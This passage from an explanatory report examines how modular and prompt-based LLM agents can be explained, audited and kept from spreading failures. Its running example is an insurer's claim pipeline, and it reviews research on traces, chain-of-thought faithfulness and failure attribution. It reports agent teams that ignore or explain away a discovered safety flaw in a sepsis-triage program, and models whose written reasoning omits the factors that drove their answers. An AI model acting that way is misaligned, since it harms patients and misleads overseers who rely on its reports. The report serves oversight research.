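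For agents, the team gave GPT-5 the traces of 50 runs by o4-mini on τ-bench's airline tasks and had it mark each run for six kinds of fault, without seeing whether the run had succeeded. The fault most closely linked to failure was losing track of the state, such as acting on a constraint that no longer held. It occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

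Chaduvula and colleagues write that the fault reduces the probability of success by 49%, the relative difference between those two rates. But a hard task could cause both the fault and the failure, and only 16 runs had the fault. For a single fault, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the team examined six. The shares also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the paper reports 28 and 22. On a second benchmark, of web tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in only 2 of 33 runs, too few successes for a comparison.

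The study also doesn't compare the two kinds of explanation on the same decisions. It applied SHAP only to a small model that predicted success from the six fault labels, not to an agent's individual calls. The argument for traces therefore depends mostly on what they contain. For example, a developer who reads that the agent used an old booking in its sixth step can open that step and check.

Few people will read a whole trace, though, so the obvious shortcut is to have a model summarise it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) compares this shortcut with a more controlled method. The method first splits the user's request into separate requirements. For each step, a model proposes whether the agent's next action treated a requirement as settled and whether anything in the trace supported that, with a pointer to the exact entry. Code discards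 pointers that don't fit and compares the two answers to assign a label. The label is "ungrounded" if the agent acted as though a requirement was settled but the trace has no support for it. A final model call turns the resulting report into prose, with instructions to use nothing else.

If the insurer's agent had refused the claim without opening the policy, this label should appear beside the policy check. The insurer would have to be careful with another label, "self grounded". The method accepts the agent's own written reflections as internal evidence, so an agent that merely noted that the policy had an exclusion could receive that label. For a policy check, only a result from the policy database should count as evidence.

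Vineis and colleagues used 548 traces from three question-answering agent architectures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote all the reports and explanations. For 32 traces, a person built a reference report by hand. The controlled method reproduced an average of 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% when the same model filled in the same form in a single call. Across the three architectures, the controlled method scored from 64% to 90%, while the single call never averaged above 8%.

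The plain-language explanations are a fairer comparison, because the form is a lot to fill in at once and one wrong detail failed an entry. Human raters rejected 46% of the directly written explanations as unfaithful to the trace, even though they found 73% of them reasonably complete. Overall, they approved of 97% of the explanations written from the controlled report and 31% of the direct ones. Of 23 direct explanations rated by both a person and a model acting as judge, the model approved of 83% and the person 22%.

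A stronger model, which the team didn't test, would probably write better direct summaries. But the result is still a good reason not to let one model summarise a refusal and another confirm that the summary is sound.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for people who review coding agents. Code copies messages, tool calls and results into fixed records, and a model then groups the records and links each conclusion to its evidence. Kim and colleagues tell reviewers that the links are an interpretation, while the records don't depend on one. They demonstrate the tool on two sessions.

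### Which rule led to the refusal

If the policy had lapsed before the accident, the program refuses the claim because the accident date is later than the lapse date, and anyone can check both dates. A prompt-based agent might also refuse, and its trace would show the lapsed policy followed by a refusal letter. The lapse would very probably be the reason, but the insurer couldn't rule out that the model would have refused even if the policy had been in force.

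The refusal over the parcels depends on whether driving home after the last delivery counts as delivery work. The pipeline leaves that judgment to the coverage call, and the code only checks whether the call returned "not covered". The insurer can therefore explain only the parts of the decision that it has put into code. Many modular systems also leave the decisive judgments to a model, which weakens the common claim that such systems are explainable by design.

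Pehlke and Jansen's (2025) decision-support system, built with GPT-5 and described in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, is a good test of the claim. It follows Vester's Sensitivity Model, a planning method in which people list the factors in a problem and score from 0 to 3 how strongly each affects every other. A factor's row total measures its influence on the others, and its column total measures their influence on it. A factor above average only on the row total is "active", meaning a possible lever. One above average on both is "critical", and the other two roles are "reactive" and "buffering". In Pehlke and Jansen's system, model calls propose the factors and scores, and code adds up the scores and assigns the roles.

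Pehlke and Jansen ran the system 100 times on a question about shipping clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries, and compared the results with a Swedish research institute's study that used the same method. On average, the system found 55.5% of the study's 26 factors, but single runs ranged from 23% to 81%. When it did find a factor, it assigned the same role as the study about 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four roles.

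A reader can trace any role back to the scores that produced it, but can't trace how GPT-5 arrived at those scores. The prompt tells the model to imitate a round table of stakeholders, and nobody can say why it gave one pair of factors a 3 and not a 2. Pehlke and Jansen point out that small changes in the scores can move a factor to another role, and they say they don't aim to make the model's internal computations transparent. The 57% isn't necessarily poor, since another group of experts might have disagreed with the Swedish study just as often. But the experiment measured only how well the system imitates that study, not whether readers could use the intermediate tables to understand a recommendation or catch a bad one.

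A GPT-5 judge gave the runs an average of 93 out of 100, the same as the human study. It also gave them 11.2 out of 14 for scenario design, a step the system leaves out. The judge may have credited the phased plan that the last module writes, and a human reader could make the same mistake with a report that looks complete.

Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, compared the two designs directly. GPT-5.1 graded 450 school essays on a scale from 1 to 6, in either one call or four. In the four-call version, three specialists graded content, structure and language, and a "chairman" set the final score. If any specialist gave a 1, the final score had to be 1, and if any gave a 2, it could be no higher than 3. Both versions received the same 12 graded examples.

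The four calls agreed slightly better with human graders than the single call did, at 0.745 against 0.717 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the gain was on the weakest essays. Of the 30 essays that deserved a 1, the four calls graded 22 correctly and the single call 14. The single call did slightly better on essays that deserved a 4, grading 63 of 103 correctly against 59.

Idowu and Almasoud describe the single call as a black box and the four-call system as "more auditable" because of its rules, but they don't measure auditability. A student learns more from three scores than from one. However, the rules are in the chairman's prompt, so a model applies them and can break them. A few lines of code would enforce the rule about a score of 1 every time and make the final call unnecessary whenever that rule applies. Each specialist's score would still be a model's judgment.

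A rule that is easy to explain can also make decisions worse. Idowu and Almasoud suspect that the cap lowers the scores of good essays with one weakness, which a single grader can weigh against their strengths. An insurer that made "any paid delivery work that day" a fixed condition could explain every refusal precisely, but some of those refusals would be unfair.

### Why the model judged as it did

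If the driver asks why his trip home counted as work, the insurer can ask the model or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before it decided. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines such text as a faithful explanation if it identifies all the factors that causally mattered and correctly describes how they combined to produce the decision. Text can be persuasive without meeting this standard.

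Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested whether an agent's answers depend on its stated reasons. A GPT-4o agent answered questions with written reasoning. Khanzadeh replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, had the agent continue from there, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 23 of 30 traces (77%). The rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the final answer still matched the original almost exactly.

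The rates by subject can't all come from the same 30 traces, because a rate of 96% needs at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% needs at least 12. Khanzadeh mentions a set of 500 questions but doesn't explain how it relates to the 30 traces.

Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is often theatre, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. By Khanzadeh's account, later steps often corrected the planted error, and those steps may well have produced the answer. A person who started from a false premise about the climate might also work back to what they knew. A safer conclusion is that when a model can answer from memory, its written reasoning is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

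A coverage decision is more like the mathematics questions, because it depends on what this driver said about this accident. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a similar task on two small Qwen models. An agent had to decide whether to move a log file that might be locked. The history gave the lock's original state and one later change, so the model had to work out the current state. With its own reasoning, one model moved the file 4 times when it was locked and 37 times when it was unlocked. When the researchers gave it the reasoning written for the opposite case, it moved the file 39 times when it was locked and 4 times when it was unlocked. The other model's counts changed in the same direction but by less, from 7 and 12 to 12 and 7.

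Swapping in reasoning of the same form also keeps the effect of format separate from the effect of content. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning is enough to change a model's behaviour, so simply counting changed decisions exaggerates how much the content matters. The content still had a modest but reliable effect when compared with neutral filler text.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. Even when the answer depends on it, the reasoning may omit other factors that influenced the answer. The same paper cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint admitted it less than 20% of the time. In the insurer's case, the model might lean towards refusing the claim because of the driver's tone or spelling, then write only about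 the exclusion.

A model can also make a decision before it writes out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call a tool from its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice, so an insurer reading it could find a sensible argument for whichever decision the model made.

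Dividing the work doesn't solve this, because the same doubt applies to every model call in a pipeline. A system with four calls may produce four rationales, but the extra text doesn't make the account more faithful. The handoffs do show which output the program acted on. If the program refuses whenever the coverage call returns "not covered", that label caused the refusal. The clause that the model cited beside the label had no effect on the program unless a later step used it. The insurer could use the clause in the decision by having another call judge the claim from that clause alone, and sending the file to an adjuster if the two calls disagree.

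Modules also make it easier to test whether a reason affected a decision. The coverage call has a short, recorded input, so the insurer can run it twenty times with the remark about parcels and twenty times without it. If most of the refusals disappear when the remark is removed, the remark mattered. The insurer can run the same test on a prompt-based agent if it saved the whole context, but it must also remove every later reference to the parcels. The test gives the driver a better answer than the model's own account would, though it doesn't show how the model weighed the remark.

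### What the law requires

European law requires companies to explain the procedure and main reasons behind a decision, but not a model's internal workings. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian mobile operator's refusal of a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It interpreted the customer's right to information under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release. The company must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's case summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. If software alone refuses the deer claim, the insurer probably owes the driver this kind of explanation. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* (2024) adds a right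 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only for a list of high-risk uses. The list's insurance entry concerns life and health policies, so a car claim probably falls outside it. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, but the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may already apply. What counts as a meaningful explanation is still unsettled, and in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asked the EU for guidelines on behalf of European consumer groups.

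## Finding and containing a failure

An insurer can clearly explain a payment that is wrong because of a mistake several steps earlier. American insurers usually pay for hitting a deer under the "comprehensive" part of a car policy, and for hitting a tree or another car under the "collision" part. Each part can have its own deductible. Suppose this driver's deductible is $750 for comprehensive and $1,500 for collision. He writes that he hit a deer, and the model classifies the claim as a collision, which is an easy mistake because hitting a deer is a collision in the everyday sense. The insurer then pays him $2,451 instead of the $3,201 it owes.

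### The wrong label in a pipeline and in a single prompt

In the code-run pipeline, the program can inspect the label when the intake module hands it to the coverage module. The simplest inspection is a schema check, which tests whether every required field is there and has a permitted value. It would reject a claim with no type or one labelled "deer", but it would accept an incorrect "collision" label. If the form also records what the car hit, a rule that compares fields can reject any "collision" claim in which the car hit an animal. The program can also make a second model call that classifies the claim from the driver's own messages, and send the file to an adjuster if the two labels differ.

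Without such a rule or second call, the error passes to the next step as well-formed output. The coverage call receives "collision" and correctly cites the collision section of the policy, and code subtracts $1,500. Every later check passes because the policy was in force and the sum is under the limit. In Dennis and colleagues' LangGraph system, one misread claim type at intake could likewise misdirect every later step. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, with the damage appearing only many steps later.

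The single prompt has no handoff to inspect, and the model may never write the label down. But the word "deer" stays in the context. When the model retrieves the policy text that includes contact with animals under comprehensive cover, it can correct its mistake by switching sections.

Nothing forces the agent to notice, though. *TRACE* (2026), which plants faults in agents' instructions to test methods for tracing them, includes a similar case. An instruction file wrongly gives $50,000 instead of $25,000 as the limit for ordinary payments, so the agent sends a $45,000 invoice to accounts instead of procurement. The data has one field showing that the invoice needs a procurement review and another showing that procurement's approval is still pending, but in the failure the test case describes, the agent ignores both. Such a mistake may be especially harmful when it shapes the agent's plan.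 *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

### What real isolation needs

Splitting the work into modules doesn't by itself stop one module's mistake from affecting the others. The insurer would also need the safeguards in this table.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
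| Typed outputs: fixed fields with permitted values | A missing or invented claim type | A wrong type from the permitted list |
| Separate permissions: each module can use only the tools its job needs | An intake call that pays the claim | A payment based on a wrong form |
| Retries: the program repeats a failed call | Timeouts and malformed replies | A misreading that the model repeats |
| A fallback that doesn't depend on the failed module | A failed module blocking or deciding the claim | An error that no check detects |

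Typed outputs work better if the permitted values include "unclear", because otherwise the model has to guess. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, a retry would pay the driver twice unless the payment system recognises the claim number and rejects the second request.

If the coverage call fails and the program gives another model or an adjuster only the same form, the fallback decision will still be based on the wrong label. The fallback needs the driver's original messages and its own access to the policy.

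A prompt-based agent can have some of this protection too. The payment tool can look for a recorded policy check, and the application's code can check the inputs to every other tool call and hand the conversation to an adjuster when a tool fails. Giving each step separate permissions is harder because the same model does every step.

### What goes wrong among several agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in multi-agent systems. Experts analyzed 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. A model then used these types to label 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks.

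| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

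Cemri and colleagues attribute much of this to how people organise the systems, not only to the models' limits. The shares don't show how much comes from dividing the work among agents. A single agent can also repeat a step, run on too long, disobey an instruction or act against its own reasoning, and those four types make up 53% of the failures. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, which require at least two agents, make up under 3%. All the traces come from multi-agent systems, so there is no single-agent baseline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that practitioners can't use the list to predict which of the 14 types a planned system is likely to suffer from.

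The last group is the most useful for containment. Many of the systems had an agent that checked the work, but the check was shallow. ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, produced a chess program that passed because the code compiled, although it broke the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the goal of the whole task, ChatDev's success rate on a small set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 points. A schema check that accepts "collision" is shallow in the same way, because it tests the form of the answer but not whether the answer fits the accident.

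### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a wrong payment has gone out, someone has to find the module and step that caused it, which is called failure attribution. This is easy for the deer claim in the pipeline, because a developer who sees "collision" on the form and "deer" in the driver's message knows that intake made the mistake. Runs in which agents exchange dozens of messages take much longer to read, so researchers have tested whether models can read them instead.

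Who&When, released in May 2025, was the first benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems to an agent and a step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Models read each log whole, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it. The best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may speak many times in a run, and a prediction counts as correct whichever of those turns it picks.

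Later models did not do much better by themselves. In *AgenTracer* (2025), with the reference solution available, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 3.4% of runs of hand-built systems and 29.5% of runs of automatically generated ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found it in 13.3% and 31.3%. Methods that first map how the steps depend on one another have since reached 29% and 52%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a further gain, but every method it compares is still much less accurate at identifying the faulty step than the responsible agent.

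### Whether a failure has one cause

These scores assume that each failure has one decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several defensible causes, so such benchmarks mark reasonable answers as wrong. In their example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they started with code, so the two blame different steps. In the deer claim, one developer might blame the intake call for writing "collision", and another might blame the coverage call for not comparing the label with the driver's words.

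To test this, In and colleagues built MP-Bench from 289 runs of 121 system configurations. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure, and gave a reason and a better action for each. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model, the answers and reasons closely matched those of the experts. They conclude that the earlier poor results came from the benchmarks, not the models.

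This seems partly right, since experts who disagree that often can't supply a single correct answer. But it is much easier for a model to match any of three experts in several tries than to name a single step. A developer also needs to know what to fix first. MP-Bench helps by ranking the steps according to how many experts blamed them, so a step that all three marked goes to the top of the list.

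Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, deal with the ambiguity by blaming the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later module was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that module, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, the coverage call is responsible for the wrong deductible only if the insurer told it to check the claim type. Experts who applied the rule independently agreed fairly well on which agent was to blame (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) and which step (0.64).

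Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs and records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Who&When recorded only outputs, and they found that in at least 21% of its cases, these aren't enough to identify the source of the failure reliably. With the full record, their best method using only the trace named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. So an insurer that logs only its modules' outputs will probably have much more trouble finding its failures, whichever design it uses.

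TraceElephant also allows a rough comparison between single-agent and multi-agent designs. It includes 44 failures from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software, and treats the agent's planning and tool-use parts as separate components. The method named the right component in 63.6% of these failures and the right step in 29.6%. For the two multi-agent systems, the figures were about 67% and 31%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it shows no sign that having several agents made failures easier to locate.

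### Where failure attribution stands now

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputes over what caused a failure by creating failures on purpose. It replays a successful run up to a chosen step and injects an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, though *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of them still have more than one acceptable answer.

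In October 2026, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao) asked three models to find the faulty step in 311 of these runs, each 30 steps long, from an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found it in all 311. The injected errors had left recognisable wording, so a perfect score on these runs doesn't require comparing a step with the ones before it.

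High benchmark scores can mislead anyone who buys or trains a tool to find failures. Xu and Gao trained small models on the benchmark's labels, and the models scored at least 99.7%. In the benchmark's runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the injected error, and the models had learned to detect that stopping point. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

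On a different benchmark, Xu and Gao separately examined 55 failures that agents had produced without injection. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them, and the word classifier found it in 20%. A good general model finds the exact step a little over half the time on these sets, but only about 30% of the time on TraceElephant. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

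Models do much better on coarser questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they only had to decide whether a failed software run was the agent's fault or came from a defective task, such as one with an unreliable test. A model that could run code and read the error logs had an agreement score of 0.833 with the human annotators, close to the annotators' score of 0.929 with each other. An insurer could use a model to separate claims that went wrong because the policy database was down from those the agent misjudged, and have a developer read the misjudged ones.

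### How often later modules repair earlier mistakes

A later module may correct a mistake that gets through a handoff. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often this happens in a pipeline where a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers after seeing the proposal, and a critic can revise the result. Barrak compared each stage's answer with the correct one to see whether the stage had repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The study tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about code, logic and general exam subjects.

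| Model | Repaired as executor | Spoiled as executor | Repaired as critic | Spoiled as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

In both roles, every model repaired more answers than it spoiled. The percentages appear to be shares of all questions, not of the wrong answers alone, so they depend on how many wrong answers a model received. As executor, Claude followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one combination, while Gemini never did. The table therefore doesn't support Barrak's suggestion that Claude is the best at repairs.

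Later stages repaired errors well when they used stronger models. GPT-4o, as planner, got 40.5% of the general exam questions wrong, but the pipeline that passed its answers to Claude and then to Gemini finished with 90.9% right. Both later stages received the original question along with the earlier answers, an arrangement that also helped a lot in Bu and colleagues' tests. A coverage call that received only "collision" could not have corrected an earlier error in this way.

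GPT-4o was much worse at repairing its own mistakes. Three GPT-4o calls in a row reached 89.0% accuracy on the code questions and 71.4% on the logic questions, exactly the same as GPT-4o's accuracy as planner.

Barrak credits the structured handoff, in which each stage receives validated output in a fixed format, with gains of up to 36 points over a simple pipeline. The largest gain was on the code questions, where the accuracy of a pipeline of three Claude calls rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But as planner in the structured pipelines, Claude answered 96.1% of these questions correctly before any handoff, compared with 53.5% when it worked alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the handoff, perhaps different instructions or a stricter answer format.

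The pipelines also added little to the best single model. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That combination matched Gemini alone on the exam questions (92.4%) and code (99.2%), and scored slightly lower on logic (83.8% against 84.5%). Three Gemini calls beat one by about a point on two of the sets. According to Barrak, the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single call.

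### When no agent checks the whole

Every stage of Barrak's pipeline answered the whole question, but in most divided systems each module does only its own part, and the parts can all look fine while the result is bad. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five Claude models. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team in which a project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

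One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less. Treatment costs $4,000 and a discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. No program can meet both goals, so whoever writes it has to decide which one to relax.

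Single agents caught a larger share of sepsis cases than teams did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour on one job therefore poorly predicted its behaviour on the other.

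Srinivasan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the run transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data and to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 4 points.

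That is good evidence for the explanation, with some reservations. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for every judgment. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The measure also uses the single agent's choice as the correct answer. A team that saves money at the patients' expense has made a worse choice by that standard, but this isn't a malfunction in the way a wrong claim type is.

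Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, helped more than adding reviewers or a group chat. Reviewers who had to approve each coder's work made little difference, even when told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job but not on the recommender. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work. On the sepsis job, the combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, also worked for Opus 4.1 on a set of consulting proposals.

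The insurer's pipeline has the same weakness. The coverage call can apply the collision section correctly and the payment code can subtract the matching deductible, but no component checks whether this driver got the right sum. A final check could do that if it received the driver's messages and the policy, and could send the claim back or stop the payment.

### When another module is worth adding

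Such a check can also make things worse. Suppose the earlier modules get a share *e* of claims wrong, and a reviewing module repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The reviewer improves the overall result only if *re* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as

*e > s / (r + s)*

If the reviewer repairs 40% of wrong claims and spoils 1% of right ones, it repairs more than it spoils only when more than about 2.4% of the claims it receives are wrong. With 1,000 claims and an error rate of 5%, it repairs 20 and spoils 9 or 10. With an error rate of 1%, it repairs 4 and spoils about 10. So a reviewer that was useful with an older model can become harmful when a better model takes over the earlier steps, unless the reviewer improves too.

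The insurer can change these numbers by choosing what the reviewer sees and what it may do. A reviewer that sees only the form will repair almost none of the wrong claim types and will add another place to fail. If the reviewer can refer a claim to an adjuster but can't overwrite the decision, a false alarm takes some of the adjuster's time but doesn't produce a wrong payment. A rule in code that compares the claim type with what the car hit raises very few false alarms, as long as both fields are right.

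Dividing the work therefore contains a failure when the failed module's output can be checked against something outside the module, such as the policy record, the driver's words or a sum that has to add up. The policy lookup and the payment calculation are easy to check this way, but the judgment about the parcels is not. The insurer could have one module list what the driver was doing that night and another read the exclusion, but if the first classifies the trip home as work, the second has no record to check that against.

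## What it costs to build, connect and change each design

The insurer has to build, pay for and maintain every check that keeps a failure from spreading. An application's lifetime costs come from building it, connecting it to the company's other systems, running it, monitoring it in use, and changing it.

| Cost | Prompt-based agent | Pipeline run by code |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Lower: one prompt and some tools | Higher: a claim form, several prompts and the code between them |
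| Connecting | Each tool needs a description the model can follow | Code calls most systems directly, sometimes through a framework that needs upkeep |
| Running | More tokens per call | More calls |
| Watching | Higher: a mistake can appear anywhere in a long trace | Lower per mistake, but more places to monitor |
| Changing | Small edits, wide retests | Edits in several places, narrower retests |

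As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured the hours a team spends maintaining each design on the same task. The table is therefore based on how the designs work, and a company's own costs could differ. Running costs depend so much on caching that either design can be cheaper.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, give a formula for the trade-off. The total cost of a system is

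*J = C_build + N·C_run + N·λ·R + C_ops*

where *N* is the number of requests, *R* the risk of failure per request, *λ* the cost of a failure and *C_ops* the operating overhead. A modular system costs more to build, and by their reckoning it pays off after

*N₀ = ΔC_build / (ΔC_run + λ·ΔR)*

requests, where *ΔC_build* is the extra building cost and the terms below the line are what it saves per request.

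Suppose the insurer's pipeline costs $60,000 more to build than a prompt-based agent, saves five cents a claim to run, and avoids one wrong payment of $200 in every 200 claims. It saves $1.05 per claim and pays off after about 57,000 claims, which takes a little over two years at 2,000 claims a month. But the break-even formula leaves out *C_ops*, which includes the cost of monitoring and changing the system. If the pipeline costs $1,000 a month more than the agent to monitor and change, it takes four and a half years to pay off, and at $2,100 more it never does. If it costs less than the agent to monitor and change, it pays off sooner.

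Singh and colleagues measured none of these costs. Much of the saving they expect comes from replacing one large model with small specialised ones, which works only where the small models are good enough.

### One new exclusion, three designs

Suppose the insurer stops covering damage that happens while the owner is renting the car out through an app. The exclusion applies to policies sold from 1 March, and older policies keep their terms until renewal.

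In a long prompt, a developer can add the rule, its start date and an instruction to ask about rentals in minutes. If the agent fetches each policy's wording through a tool, the prompt may need no edit at all, because the model can read the new clause in the policy and ask the driver about it. But the retest covers everything the prompt controls, including claims unrelated to rentals. The agent might start asking every driver whether the car was rented out, treat a car borrowed from a brother as a rental, or refuse claims under old policies. A second exclusion next to the one on paid delivery work could also make the model stricter about deliveries.

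In a prompt-composed agent, the developer edits only the coverage file. The reviewer sees a short change in a file with a clear owner, which is an improvement on one prompt that several teams edit. But the model receives the same text as it would from a single prompt, so the change needs just as much retesting. If other agents, such as one that answers complaints, include the same coverage file, they need retesting too.

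In the pipeline, the exclusion needs a new field on the claim form, an instruction telling the intake call how to fill it in, and a comparison of the policy's start date with 1 March, which can be done in code. The insurer has to retest intake, the coverage step and the handoff between them, but the payment calculation stays the same. The most likely undetected failure is a half-finished change. If a developer adds the exclusion to the coverage prompt but forgets the form, the coverage call receives no record that the car was rented out. The coverage tests still pass, because their author entered the rental on the test forms by hand.

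### Why separate text files still affect each other

A model's attention runs across all the files in a prompt, so even a sentence about tone of voice can affect the coverage decision. Functions in a program are better isolated, since one cannot read another's private variables. How well a heading keeps two files separate depends on the model's training.

Lin and Liu tested how much this matters in career-ops, an open-source agent that compares job descriptions with a candidate's background. They examined one of its scores, which rates from 1 to 5 how well the candidate's CV matches the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 job descriptions three times each with the original prompt and with three altered versions, for a total of 144 trials.

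| Change to the other text | Average score | Shift from the original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | |
| An unrelated 200-line module on judging recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 (−0.19 to +0.11) |
| One irrelevant job type added to the shared rules | 2.89 | +0.17 (+0.03 to +0.31) |
| New heading levels, emoji and section order | 2.64 | −0.08 (−0.25 to +0.08) |

Only the extra job type had a detectable effect, with *d* = 0.63, where *d* is the average shift divided by how much the shift varied between job descriptions. Eight of the 12 jobs scored higher, but the agent's recommendation never changed. Lin and Liu point out that ordinary testing checks decisions, so it would have missed the drift. If an insurer's agent sends every claim with a risk score above 3 to an adjuster, an edit to a shared list of claim types could change the number of referrals.

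The experiment covers one system, one model and 12 job descriptions, and the result is borderline. With 12 pairs, a *d* of 0.63 gives a *t* statistic of about 2.2, which is almost exactly the usual threshold for significance. The edit was also more closely related to the CV score than it sounds. It added the new job type to the table that the agent uses to classify jobs, and Lin and Liu chose the CV score because it depends most directly on that table. The recipe module, which had nothing to do with jobs, had no detectable effect. So the experiment is better evidence that an edit to shared rules can change a neighbouring score than that any edit can affect anything.

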